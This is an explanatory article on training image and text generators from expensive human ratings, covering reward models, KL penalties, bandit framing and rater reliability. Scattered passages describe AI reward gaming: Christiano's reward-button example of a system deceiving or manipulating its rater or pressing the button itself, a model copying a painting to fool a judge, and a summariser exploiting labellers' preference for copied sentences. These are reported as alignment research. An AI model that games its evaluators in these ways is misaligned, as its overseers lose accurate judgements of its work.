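# Optimising image and text generators against expensive human judgements

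## Conditional generation and why its quality is hard to score automatically

Conditional generation means producing an output to fit an input, such as a picture to match a description, a translation of a sentence, or a reply to a question. The model that does this is the *generator*, and the input is the *prompt*. For some of these tasks, such as those whose output is a number or a program, a computer can test the result, but many tasks have no such test. Nobody has a formula for whether a picture is beautiful or a summary useful, so the only dependable score is a *human rating*, meaning any judgement a person makes of an output's quality. Each rating takes time and money, and a generator can produce far more outputs than people can judge. Improving the generator is then an optimisation problem whose objective is slow and expensive to measure.

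*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses the caption "the moon is over the cow" as a test case. A picture with the cow above the moon contains both objects but does not match the caption, and a picture that puts the moon in the right place may still be ugly.

Summarisation is another example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise posts from the forum site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, in weather too cool for swimming. A summary could mention the bicycle, his nerves or the festival, and several different choices would serve a reader who sees only the summary.

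A generator is a probability distribution $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan et al., 2023) defines summarisation, translation, dialogue and image captioning this way. The same prompt can yield a different output on each draw, so improving a generator means shifting the whole distribution towards better outputs.

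### How the outputs come about

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes in the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw, appends it and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

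$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts the number of possible 20-token sentences, with a vocabulary of 50,000, at about $10^{94}$.

Diffusion and flow models, which Holderrieth and Erives (2025), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, describe as the state of the art for images and video, work on the whole picture at once. The process starts from an image of pure random noise. At each step a neural network takes the noisy image, the time $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the prompt, and outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, which sets how every pixel should change to bring the image nearer to the clean images compatible with it. The program moves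 the image a short way accordingly:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(x_i; t_i, c)$$

Time runs from 1 (noise) down to 0 (finished picture). *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 steps per image. The broad layout settles early and the fine detail late. In the plain version, only the starting noise is random, so two different pictures for one caption come from different starting noise. The split between text and images is more habit than necessity. *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes a flow that turns noise into text answers.

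### Why imitating people does not aim at quality

Both kinds of generator first learn by imitation. Developers adjust a language model's parameters to make recorded human text as probable as possible. For a flow model, the goal is for the end points of the process to follow the same distribution as the training data (Holderrieth and Shprints, 2026, *Flow Matching*). Neither objective includes a term for how good an output is.

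In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the wiki Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the consequences for a question-answering system. The common approach is to have people write answers to a database of questions and train the system to reproduce them. This discards most of the structure of the task, because every answer that differs from the recorded one gets a reward of zero, whether it is excellent or nonsense. Developers can restore some of the structure by recording several answers per question or by rewarding answers similar to the recorded one, but Christiano considers these fixes very incomplete, and they need tuning for each domain.

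Imitation also makes the system answer as a person would, which may not be the best it can do. It will not learn to use stiff, formulaic wording where that is its clearest option, to do better than the human writers on questions it finds easy, or to admit ignorance of a piece of common sense instead of guessing. Christiano's alternative is to let the system answer and then score its answer. These scores cover only the answers the system gives at that moment, so somebody has to score new ones as it changes.

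A payoff of zero may overstate the problem, because a model trained on millions of examples generalises and gives some probability to many reasonable answers, rather than memorising one per question. But in the limit it approaches the distribution of what people write, including poor answers. Stiennon and colleagues raise the same problem for summaries. They note that the likelihood objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the choice between two synonyms, and that it pushes the model to give probability to every human example, however bad. They add that when a model writes at length, it continues from its own earlier words, which may look unlike anything in the training text, and quality can decline as a result.

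Human ratings suggest that a model trained to imitate people's summaries can be limited by the quality of those summaries. Raters who marked summaries out of 7 gave full marks to 23% of those that Reddit posters had written. The model trained to imitate such summaries got full marks 20% of the time, so it had nearly matched its examples, but most of its summaries still fell short of full marks.

The gap is similar for images. Developers pre-train on huge, weakly curated collections, so a flow model learns to match a distribution that contains many dull pictures. McAllister and colleagues observe that people want more beauty, better composition and more expressive lighting, but that nobody can write this "true reward" as a loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

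### Word overlap as a score for text

If imitation is the wrong target, the obvious alternative is to replace human judges with a formula that approximates quality. For text, the usual formulas count the *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive words, that the generated text shares with a good output recorded for the same prompt. ROUGE, made for summaries, can measure recall (the share of the recorded text's n-grams that appear in the generated text), precision (the share of the generated text's n-grams that appear in the recorded text) or a combination of the two. BLEU, made for translation, combines precision over several values of *n* and penalises outputs that are too short.

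The beach post shows how coarse this is. The poster's own summary has 21 words. A summary by the imitation-trained model and one by the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgements each recover 11 of them, so their single-word recall is the same. Yet only the second mentions that this is a first date, that he is cycling and that he is nervous.

Overlap metrics can also rank a false text above a true one. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two summaries of the Apollo 11 mission are compared with a reference summary. The one with the higher ROUGE score repeats the reference nearly word for word but says the astronauts landed on Mars and collected Martian samples. The other is correct but uses "main goal" and "moon rocks" where the reference has "primary purpose" and "lunar samples".

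Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE become less useful as the generator improves. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their imitation-trained models, ROUGE picked the one that raters preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs from their model trained on human judgements, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A plausible explanation is that weak summaries differ in obvious ways that show up as missing words, while good ones differ in accuracy and emphasis, which mostly do not. Researchers still relied heavily on ROUGE. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), every paper that introduced a summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% reported no other automatic score.

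### Image–text similarity as a score for pictures

An image generator's output has no recorded picture to be compared with, so the standard automatic score, CLIPScore, compares it with the prompt. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Matching images and captions have embeddings that are close together. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the picture's embedding and the prompt's.

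CLIP handles the presence of things much better than the relations between them. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP rates a picture of a green vintage car as more similar to "blue vintage car" than to "green vintage car". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, traced such errors to the step that compares image and text. Each embedding on its own records which attribute belongs to which object, but the comparison loses that information. The cow and the moon are therefore a hard case. On Winoground, a benchmark where each item has two images and two captions to pair up, Lin and colleagues report that CLIPScore got 7.8% of items fully right, against 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

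CLIP similarity is also biased against detail. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that it behaves roughly like the information an image shares with its caption, divided by the square root of the product of the information in each. Texture, atmosphere and background that the caption doesn't mention increase the divisor and lower the score. When they generated pictures from richer versions of the same prompts, similarity to the original caption fell from 0.340 to 0.326, while the score from a separate aesthetic predictor rose. Some of that drop may be deserved, since a more elaborate picture can stray from a simple caption. CLIP similarity is harder to defend as a training target. When they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to maximise it directly, the model's mean score on GenEval, which uses object detection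 to check items, counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

Automatic scores can disagree with human judgements. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), generators edited images in five successive steps. CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2, while human quality scores fell by 44% on average. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic metrics with human scores on 2,400 images. CLIPScore's rank correlation with human scores ranged from 0.22 for prompts about numbers of objects to 0.54 for prompts about texture. Newer metrics that use another model's answers to questions about the image often did better, but unevenly. DA Score, for example, reached 0.77 on colour but only 0.30 on arrangement in depth. These images came from older generators, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

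Automatic scores are still useful because they cost almost nothing and catch gross mismatches. This is presumably why *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) still reports CLIP Score, with a warning about fine compositional errors. But they are poor targets to optimise. The main alternative is a *reward model*, which developers train on human ratings to predict new ones.

### Terms for changing a generator

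The terms for raising a score come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on what it does instead of from examples of what to do. The *policy* is the rule that chooses each action. Here the policy is the generator, and for a language model each action is the next token. The *reward* is the number the optimiser tries to raise. A summary gets one reward, after its last token, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this number shows neither where the mistakes are nor what a correct output would look like.

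A *policy gradient* method samples outputs $y$ from the generator, scores them, and shifts the parameters $\theta$ to make high-reward outputs more probable. The gradient of the average reward equals the average of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input. This requires a derivative only of the generator's probabilities, so the reward $R$ can be a person's click on a button.

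*Fine-tuning* means further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, and it nearly always starts from a model that has already learned by imitation. That model is worth keeping as a fixed point of comparison, the *reference model*, because optimisation can carry the generator a long way from it. The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

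The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives two summaries of the beach post, each with probability about one half. If fine-tuning moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). If the generator always gives the first summary, it is 0.69. If the generator always gives a third summary that the reference model produces once in a thousand draws, it is 6.9. The divergence therefore rises only a little when the generator loses variety, but a lot when it favours outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Summing over $10^{94}$ texts is impossible, but averaging the log ratio over sampled outputs estimates the divergence.

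Stiennon and colleagues subtract a multiple of this log ratio, called a *KL penalty*, from the reward. They do this to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. For images, McAllister and colleagues stress that anything the reward does not measure can change unchecked during fine-tuning. For instance, a reward for legible lettering can make the text in a picture sharp but the rest of the picture worse.

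## Treating a human rating as the objective to be maximised

Let $H(x, y)$ be the average rating that people would give to output $y$ for prompt $x$. Prompts come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, such as the posts on a forum, and the generator $P_\theta$ supplies the outputs. The developer wants the parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected rating:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[H(x, y)]$$

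If $H$ were a formula, reinforcement learning could optimise this objective directly. But only people can evaluate $H$, and each answer they give is noisy: $h = H(x, y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ depends on who answered and on what day. Averaging reduces the noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many answers. The answers also don't include a gradient. A rater can call a picture dull, but cannot state how much less dull it would become if each pixel changed a little. The optimiser therefore has information about $H$ only at the rated outputs, and must estimate it everywhere else.

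One human preference costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, according to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook still under revision in 2026. A judgement by a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

Finally, labels lose value as the generator changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that developers improved over repeated rounds in a live product, adding new preference labels each time. Reward models trained on earlier rounds picked the preferred reply in about 55–60% of later comparisons on static chat data and 50–55% on interactive chat data; guessing would give 50%. Noise in the new labels may explain some of this weakness, but noise alone would not explain why accuracy on a batch rose once training included it. The old labels did no harm, since newer reward models kept their accuracy on earlier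 batches.

New labels can also become harder to give. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, covers 14 weekly batches totalling over a million comparisons. As the model improved, the share of pairs that raters found nearly equal rose sharply.

### Supervised learning, bandits and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, once someone has labelled a photograph as a cat, that label determines the loss for any answer from any classifier, including classifiers trained later. A human rating applies only to the output that was rated. If one summary of the beach post gets 6 out of 7, the score of the next summary is still unknown, and a different generator may never write the first one. Christiano draws this contrast in the Arbital essay and adds that a system that interacts with people also changes the situations it encounters. For instance, users may reply to its mistakes with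 unusually explicit instructions, which no database of ordinary human conversation contains.

The *contextual bandit* is a closer match. In each round the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward for that action alone, and its choice has no effect on the next context. Here the prompt is the context and the complete output is the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this view for language models, and *REBEL* (2024) notes that it also fits diffusion models. The number of actions grows exponentially with the length of the output, so the learner cannot follow the textbook strategy of trying each action a few times. It has to generalise from the outputs that people have rated to similar unrated ones.

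An ordinary bandit also gets its reward in every round for free. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sees a reward only if it pays a fixed query cost $c$. Over $n$ rounds, it tries to minimise its regret:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward of the action taken in round $t$ (which counts whether or not the learner sees it), and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner pays to see that reward and 0 otherwise.

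Paying to observe rewards raises the worst-case growth of regret from $n^{1/2}$, the rate for an ordinary bandit, to $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000. The increase comes from actions that are almost equally good. In an ordinary bandit, trying the slightly worse action loses only the small difference in reward, but a paying learner also owes the full price of each observation, however small that difference is.

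Krueger and colleagues also show that the best plan is to pay for queries for a while and then stop for good. Without a query, the learner gains no information in that round and has fewer rounds left in which to use any it might buy later, so a query that was not worth its price before is not worth it now. But a rule that values each query separately stops too early, because a single answer seldom changes which action looks best. These results assume a fixed set of actions, whereas a generator in training may move to a kind of output that nobody has rated, which can make labels worth buying again. Developers also care mainly about the finished generator, so poor outputs during training waste little beyond computing time.

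In ordinary reinforcement learning, actions affect later decisions. A thermostat that switches the heater on, for example, changes the temperature it will next respond to. Lambert points out that when the learner is a language model, its summary of one post does not determine which post comes next, and its reward comes from a learned model of human preferences rather than from the environment.

Even if each token counts as a separate action, the learner has no unknown environment to explore, because the result of appending a token is perfectly predictable. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the whole-output view loses information, because one score for a whole summary does not show which parts helped. In robotics and games, researchers often model the score of a long behaviour as a sum of scores for its steps, which lets the learned reward pick out the steps that helped. The bandit view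 also fits long conversations poorly, because a user's next question depends on the last reply.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

In 2016 Christiano proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* as a way to study the shortage of ratings separately from other difficulties. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, here one prompt and one output. The learner sees its reward only in labelled episodes, but it has to perform well in unlabelled ones too. In one version of the problem, each episode has a fixed chance of being labelled. In another, the learner chooses which episodes to have labelled.

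Christiano suggests measuring performance against $N + 1000F$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $F$ is the number with labels. A learner can then run up to 1,000 extra episodes for each label it saves. The factor of 1,000 is a convention, but a reasonable one, since it implies that producing an output and learning from it costs a tenth of a cent if a label costs a dollar.

The crudest approach is to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled episodes and ignore the rest, which makes learning very slow. Any improvement has to come from the unlabelled episodes. A robot can use these to learn how its surroundings respond to its movements, which requires no reward. A text or image generator has no such surroundings, so its unlabelled outputs help mainly when a reward model predicts their ratings and those predictions are used as rewards.

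Kaufmann and colleagues observe that splitting the work between a reward model and a generator leads naturally to this kind of semi-supervised learning. They also report that Christiano's term is now rarely used, and they treat the idea as part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual name for training on human judgements.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is also easy to test. Researchers can take any task with a known reward, hide most of the rewards and see how much performance drops.

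### The first experiments with GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried this scheme at OpenAI on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four outputs. Offering four spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four options, and then trained the generator for 2 million episodes to raise the predicted reward minus a KL penalty. They used separate networks for the reward model and the generator. Sharing one network failed because the reward model, which had at most 60,000 labels, overfitted when it trained alongside a generator with 2 million episodes.

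The table gives a rough estimate of what the reward model saved, assuming 30 seconds and one dollar per judgement. It also applies Christiano's measure with $N$ at 2 million. The last column is approximate because each label in this experiment was a choice among four outputs, not a score for one episode.

| Human judgements | Hours at 30 seconds | Cost in dollars | $N + 1000F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
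| 2,000,000 (every episode) | 16,700 | 2,000,000 | 2,002 million |
| 60,000 (summaries) | 500 | 60,000 | 62 million |
| 5,000 (style) | 42 | 5,000 | 7 million |

Rating every episode would take one person about eight years of full-time work, while 5,000 labels take about a week. Labelling actually takes longer than this, because a Reddit post of the maximum length plus four summaries is nearly 600 words, which takes perhaps two and a half minutes to read. At that rate, 60,000 labels take 2,500 hours. The contractor, Scale AI, also had to test its workers with extra questions and discard the answers of those who did badly.

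Evaluation is expensive too. To compare two summarisers, Ziegler and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 1,024 articles. They report 11 such comparisons on each of two datasets. These required about 67,600 judgements, more than they used to train any one model.

**A simulated labeller.** "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" first tested its method with a program in place of the human labeller. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews estimated how positive each text was, and the program always chose the output with the highest score. Because this true reward could be computed, the paper could compare training through a reward model with training on the true reward directly. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters did nearly as well through the reward model as with direct access. After 2 million episodes, both fell short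 of the best achievable trade-off between reward and drift from the original model, though longer training closed most of that gap. This is strong evidence that a modest number of choices can convey a complicated reward, although people, unlike the simulated labeller, sometimes contradict themselves.

**Style.** In two tasks with human labellers, the generator continued a book excerpt in a way that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. After training with 5,000 labels, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for positivity and 86% for description. They also preferred them 77% of the time to those of a model trained on the review classifier, even though that model had unlimited access to the classifier's scores. Using 20,000 labels brought no improvement. A likely reason is that GPT-2 had already learned to recognise sentiment and description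 from its training text, so the labels were needed only to select them.

In one run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the generator soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and only discovered the problem once training had finished.

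The harder tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (the CNN/Daily Mail dataset). The table shows the share of articles on which labellers preferred the model trained with 60,000 labels over each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
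| Imitation first, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Same method with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| 60,000 labels, all collected before training | 64% | 65% |

More labels did not always produce a better model. On Reddit posts, the model with 30,000 labels beat the one with 60,000. Sampling error with 1,024 articles is about 1.6 percentage points, far too little to explain this result. Differences between training runs are a better explanation, and Ziegler and colleagues could not easily average them out because every repeat would have needed new human labels.

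The last row shows when the labels were collected. In *offline* collection, people label only outputs of the original generator. In *online* collection, they keep labelling outputs of the current one. For the online case, the researchers trained the reward model at the start and retrained it 19 times as labels arrived. Labelling was heaviest early on, with three quarters of the labels that remained after the start scheduled by the halfway point.

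Online collection made no difference to style, but it helped with summaries. The preference for the online model on Reddit posts is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table. The online model was also preferred on news, though each result comes from single training runs. The offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries. Online collection also had practical drawbacks, since a fault in labelling, reward modelling or generator training stopped all three, and bad labellers were often caught too late. The researchers concluded that collecting labels in large batches between training runs would be a better compromise.

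The labels were noisy. When choosing among four options, two labellers picked the same output 38% of the time for positivity and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the paper's authors agreed with each other about 61% of the time on both tasks, so part of the disagreement came from the tasks and part from the labelling. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the generator changed.

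The summarisation model that beat human-written summaries mostly copied. Its summaries consisted of whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. It did choose what to copy. It repeated the first three words of a Reddit post in 28% of cases, but in only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or a filler such as "hi" or "so". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this does not show that the reward model had learned anything subtle.

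Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the news articles. The model trained only by imitation was accurate on 8 and 19, because it paraphrased and often mixed up names or events. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, and their instructions did not mention copying, so in one sense the copying model met the stated criteria.

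This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a shortcut for judging summaries, because a sentence that appears word for word in the article is quick to verify. They describe the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and the quality the labellers judged.

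### Whether a rating defines the goal or is evidence about it

Calling this a mismatch assumes that a summary can be worse than its rating suggests. Researchers disagree about whether that makes sense. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". Lambert calls human judgements an indirect metric for the reward that developers actually want.

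For some tasks it is natural to let the rating define the goal. Lambert asks which of two chatbots wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this has no answer to look up. Similarly, if a person wants a picture to enjoy and enjoys the one they get, it is hard to say what they are missing. A developer who believes the raters are wrong needs some other standard to judge them by, but the developer asked raters because there was no such standard.

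Christiano uses the example of a reward button to argue for treating ratings as evidence. A person presses the button whenever a system does well, and training maximises the number of presses. A sufficiently capable system would learn to deceive or manipulate the person, or to press the button itself, and this would count as success because presses define success. Christiano would prefer a system that treats a press as information about which behaviour is good, because deceiving the person would then only destroy that information.

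Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is one way to set this up. People evaluate a small share of episodes slowly and carefully, and these evaluations are the true reward. On the rest, the system can use button presses as a cheap signal, to the extent that they predict the careful verdict. For summaries, an editor could check each statement against the post and ask what is missing, while quick ratings cover many more outputs. An obvious objection is that the editor's verdict is also a human rating, so the same question applies to it. Christiano accepts that designing a reliable evaluation is a serious challenge, but thinks it is much easier when the evaluation can be expensive.

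Care may not be enough, however. In another of Christiano's examples, a system is supposed to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing painting with a few changes. The system needs only one painting to make the copy, but to rule out copying, a judge would have to compare the picture with every painting the system might have used. The system can therefore fool even a judge who is cleverer than it is, because its computation contains information that the judge lacks.

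Christiano proposes showing the judge how the picture was made. This is simple if the system accessed a particular painting while generating the picture, but much harder if training has stored the painting in its parameters. Developers could train the system to point out similar pictures in its training data, but doing so may lower its rating, so this aim conflicts with maximising the rating.

The disagreement can be put in terms of the objective. If ratings are only evidence, then

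$$H(x, y) = V(x, y) + b(x, y)$$

where $V$ is the quality that the developer wants and $b$ is the error that raters share, such as a liking for copied sentences. Asking more people of the same kind averages out the noise $\varepsilon$ but leaves $b$ untouched. Maximising $H$ then favours outputs on which $b$ is large, especially when many outputs have similar $V$. An evaluation by the same people cannot reveal the problem. Ziegler and colleagues make this point about their own results: a high score from the labellers who trained the model shows that it fits their judgements, and leaves open whether those judgements capture what matters.

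The case for treating ratings as the definition of quality is therefore strongest for matters of taste, and weak for accuracy or originality, where a rater can be wrong about a fact. Even for taste the case is imperfect, because a picture that pleases someone at a glance may bore them after a minute. A project can test this by giving some outputs to raters with more time or information. If their ratings differ systematically from the quick ones, the quick ratings were evidence of quality rather than its definition, and the size of the difference is an estimate of $b$.

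## What raters are asked and how reliable their answers are

The format of the question raters are asked affects how long each judgement takes, how much information it provides and how well raters agree.

| Format | What the rater does | Most it can convey | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Accepts or rejects one output | 1 bit | How good or how bad |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Places one output on a scale | 2.3 bits | What this rater means by a 4 |
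| Choice between two | Picks the better output | 1 bit | How good either output is |
| Best of four | Picks one output | 2 bits | The order of the other three |
| Ranking of four | Sorts all the outputs | 4.6 bits | How good any of them is |
| Marked regions | Paints over the flaws in an image | Depends on the detail | How much each flaw matters |

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The third column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is the most information, in bits, that one answer can give if the rater never makes mistakes.

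Ranking a group of images gives a comparison for every pair, but these comparisons are not independent. In *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), contractors ranked images in groups of four, and each ranking counted as six comparisons, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C, so it conveys at most 4.6 bits, rather than the 6 that six independent comparisons could convey. One misplaced image can also make up to three comparisons wrong.

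The best format depends on what the rater is looking for. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), the same six raters judged generated images in several formats. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For visual flaws such as malformed hands, alpha was 0.39 when raters gave scores from 1 to 5 and 0.82 when they painted over the flaws. For lettering in the picture, it was 0.63 with yes-or-no answers, 0.81 with scores and 0.89 when raters checked each word. The paper also reports that large disagreements about flaws fell from 62% of images to none. This drop is less impressive than it sounds, because painted regions count as a large disagreement only if two raters differ by 40% of the whole picture.

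Raters sometimes lack the knowledge to answer. When asked whether an image showed a named landmark, character or artistic style, they chose "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing them three reference pictures reduced this to 2.5%.

### Why scores drift, and what comparisons lose

Raters may use the same scale differently, with one giving a 4 where another gives a 3. Nguyen and colleagues examined crowd workers' scores for 7,200 translated sentences and found that a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from an individual rater. Raters agreed more on very good and very bad translations. A finer scale can tire raters without making their scores more accurate.

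Scores also shift over time, as Ziegler and colleagues found with their 1-to-10 scale. This is probably because raters judge each output against others they have seen recently. A summary that scored 7 when most were poor may score 5 once most are good, so the average score can stay flat while the generator improves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this drift.

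Comparisons avoid much of the problem, because a strict rater is equally strict with both outputs. To turn comparisons into scores, most projects use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each output a hidden score $s$ and assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

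Suppose one summary of the beach post scores 2 and another scores 1. The gap is 1, so the chance that a rater prefers the first is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. A developer fits the scores by choosing the values that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Comparing two excellent summaries can thus produce the same data as comparing two terrible ones. If raters compare only outputs for the same prompt, their choices also cannot show whether the generator handles one prompt better than another. The model assumes that preferences form a consistent order, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted gaps depend on the raters as well as the outputs, because careless raters choose more randomly, which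 makes the gaps smaller.

A project can combine scores and comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts score and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The researchers ranked the paintings mainly from the comparisons and used those whose scores the experts agreed on to fix the scale from 1 to 5.

### What noise costs

A simple way to price an unreliable label is to treat it as a *symmetric noisy channel*. Suppose one of two outputs really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the rater picks it with probability $p$. The label then carries

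$$I(p) = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.75$ this is about 0.19, and at $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.53. One label from the more accurate rater is therefore worth nearly three from the other. At $p = 0.6$ a label carries only 0.03 bits, so it takes about 18 of them to match one label that is right 90% of the time.

Without an answer key, nobody can directly measure the probability $p$ that a rater is right, but agreement between raters gives a rough estimate. If two raters have the same $p$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 62.5% implies that raters are right 75% of the time, and agreement of 82% implies that they are right 90% of the time. If raters share a bias, they agree more often than this without being more accurate.

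The formula also shows how much information repeated labels provide. Three raters who are each right 75% of the time provide about 0.57 bits if they judge three different pairs. If they all judge the same pair, they provide 0.45 bits, or 0.37 if only the majority's choice is recorded. New pairs therefore provide more information per label for training, but measuring how much raters disagree requires repeated labels.

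### Star ratings against pairwise choices in translation

An early attempt to train a translation model on real users' ratings failed. It used 148,000 star ratings that users of an e-commerce site had given to translations of about 70,000 product titles. The same methods worked on simulated ratings, so the researchers suspected that the users' ratings were unreliable.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) followed this up with a controlled comparison. University students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students scored the translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 compared them in 400 pairs and could choose "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether raters agreed with themselves. The first four rows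 of the table give Krippendorff's alpha, and the last gives BLEU, the word-overlap score, after training.

| | Scores from 1 to 5 | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting each rater's scale | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
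| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The adjustment subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the spread of their scores, which corrects for any habit of scoring high or low. There is no equivalent correction for choices between two translations. Raters were more consistent with themselves when choosing, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. They also found choosing slightly easier, except when the translations were similar or equally bad.

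To test the effect on learning, Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of label and used its predictions to train the translation model. The reward model also learned from 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts, so its predictions did not depend only on the 800 human-rated translations. Scores led to a larger improvement than choices, but this doesn't show that a score is the better label. The students scored 800 separate translations and compared 400 pairs, and a choice between two translations doesn't indicate whether both were bad.

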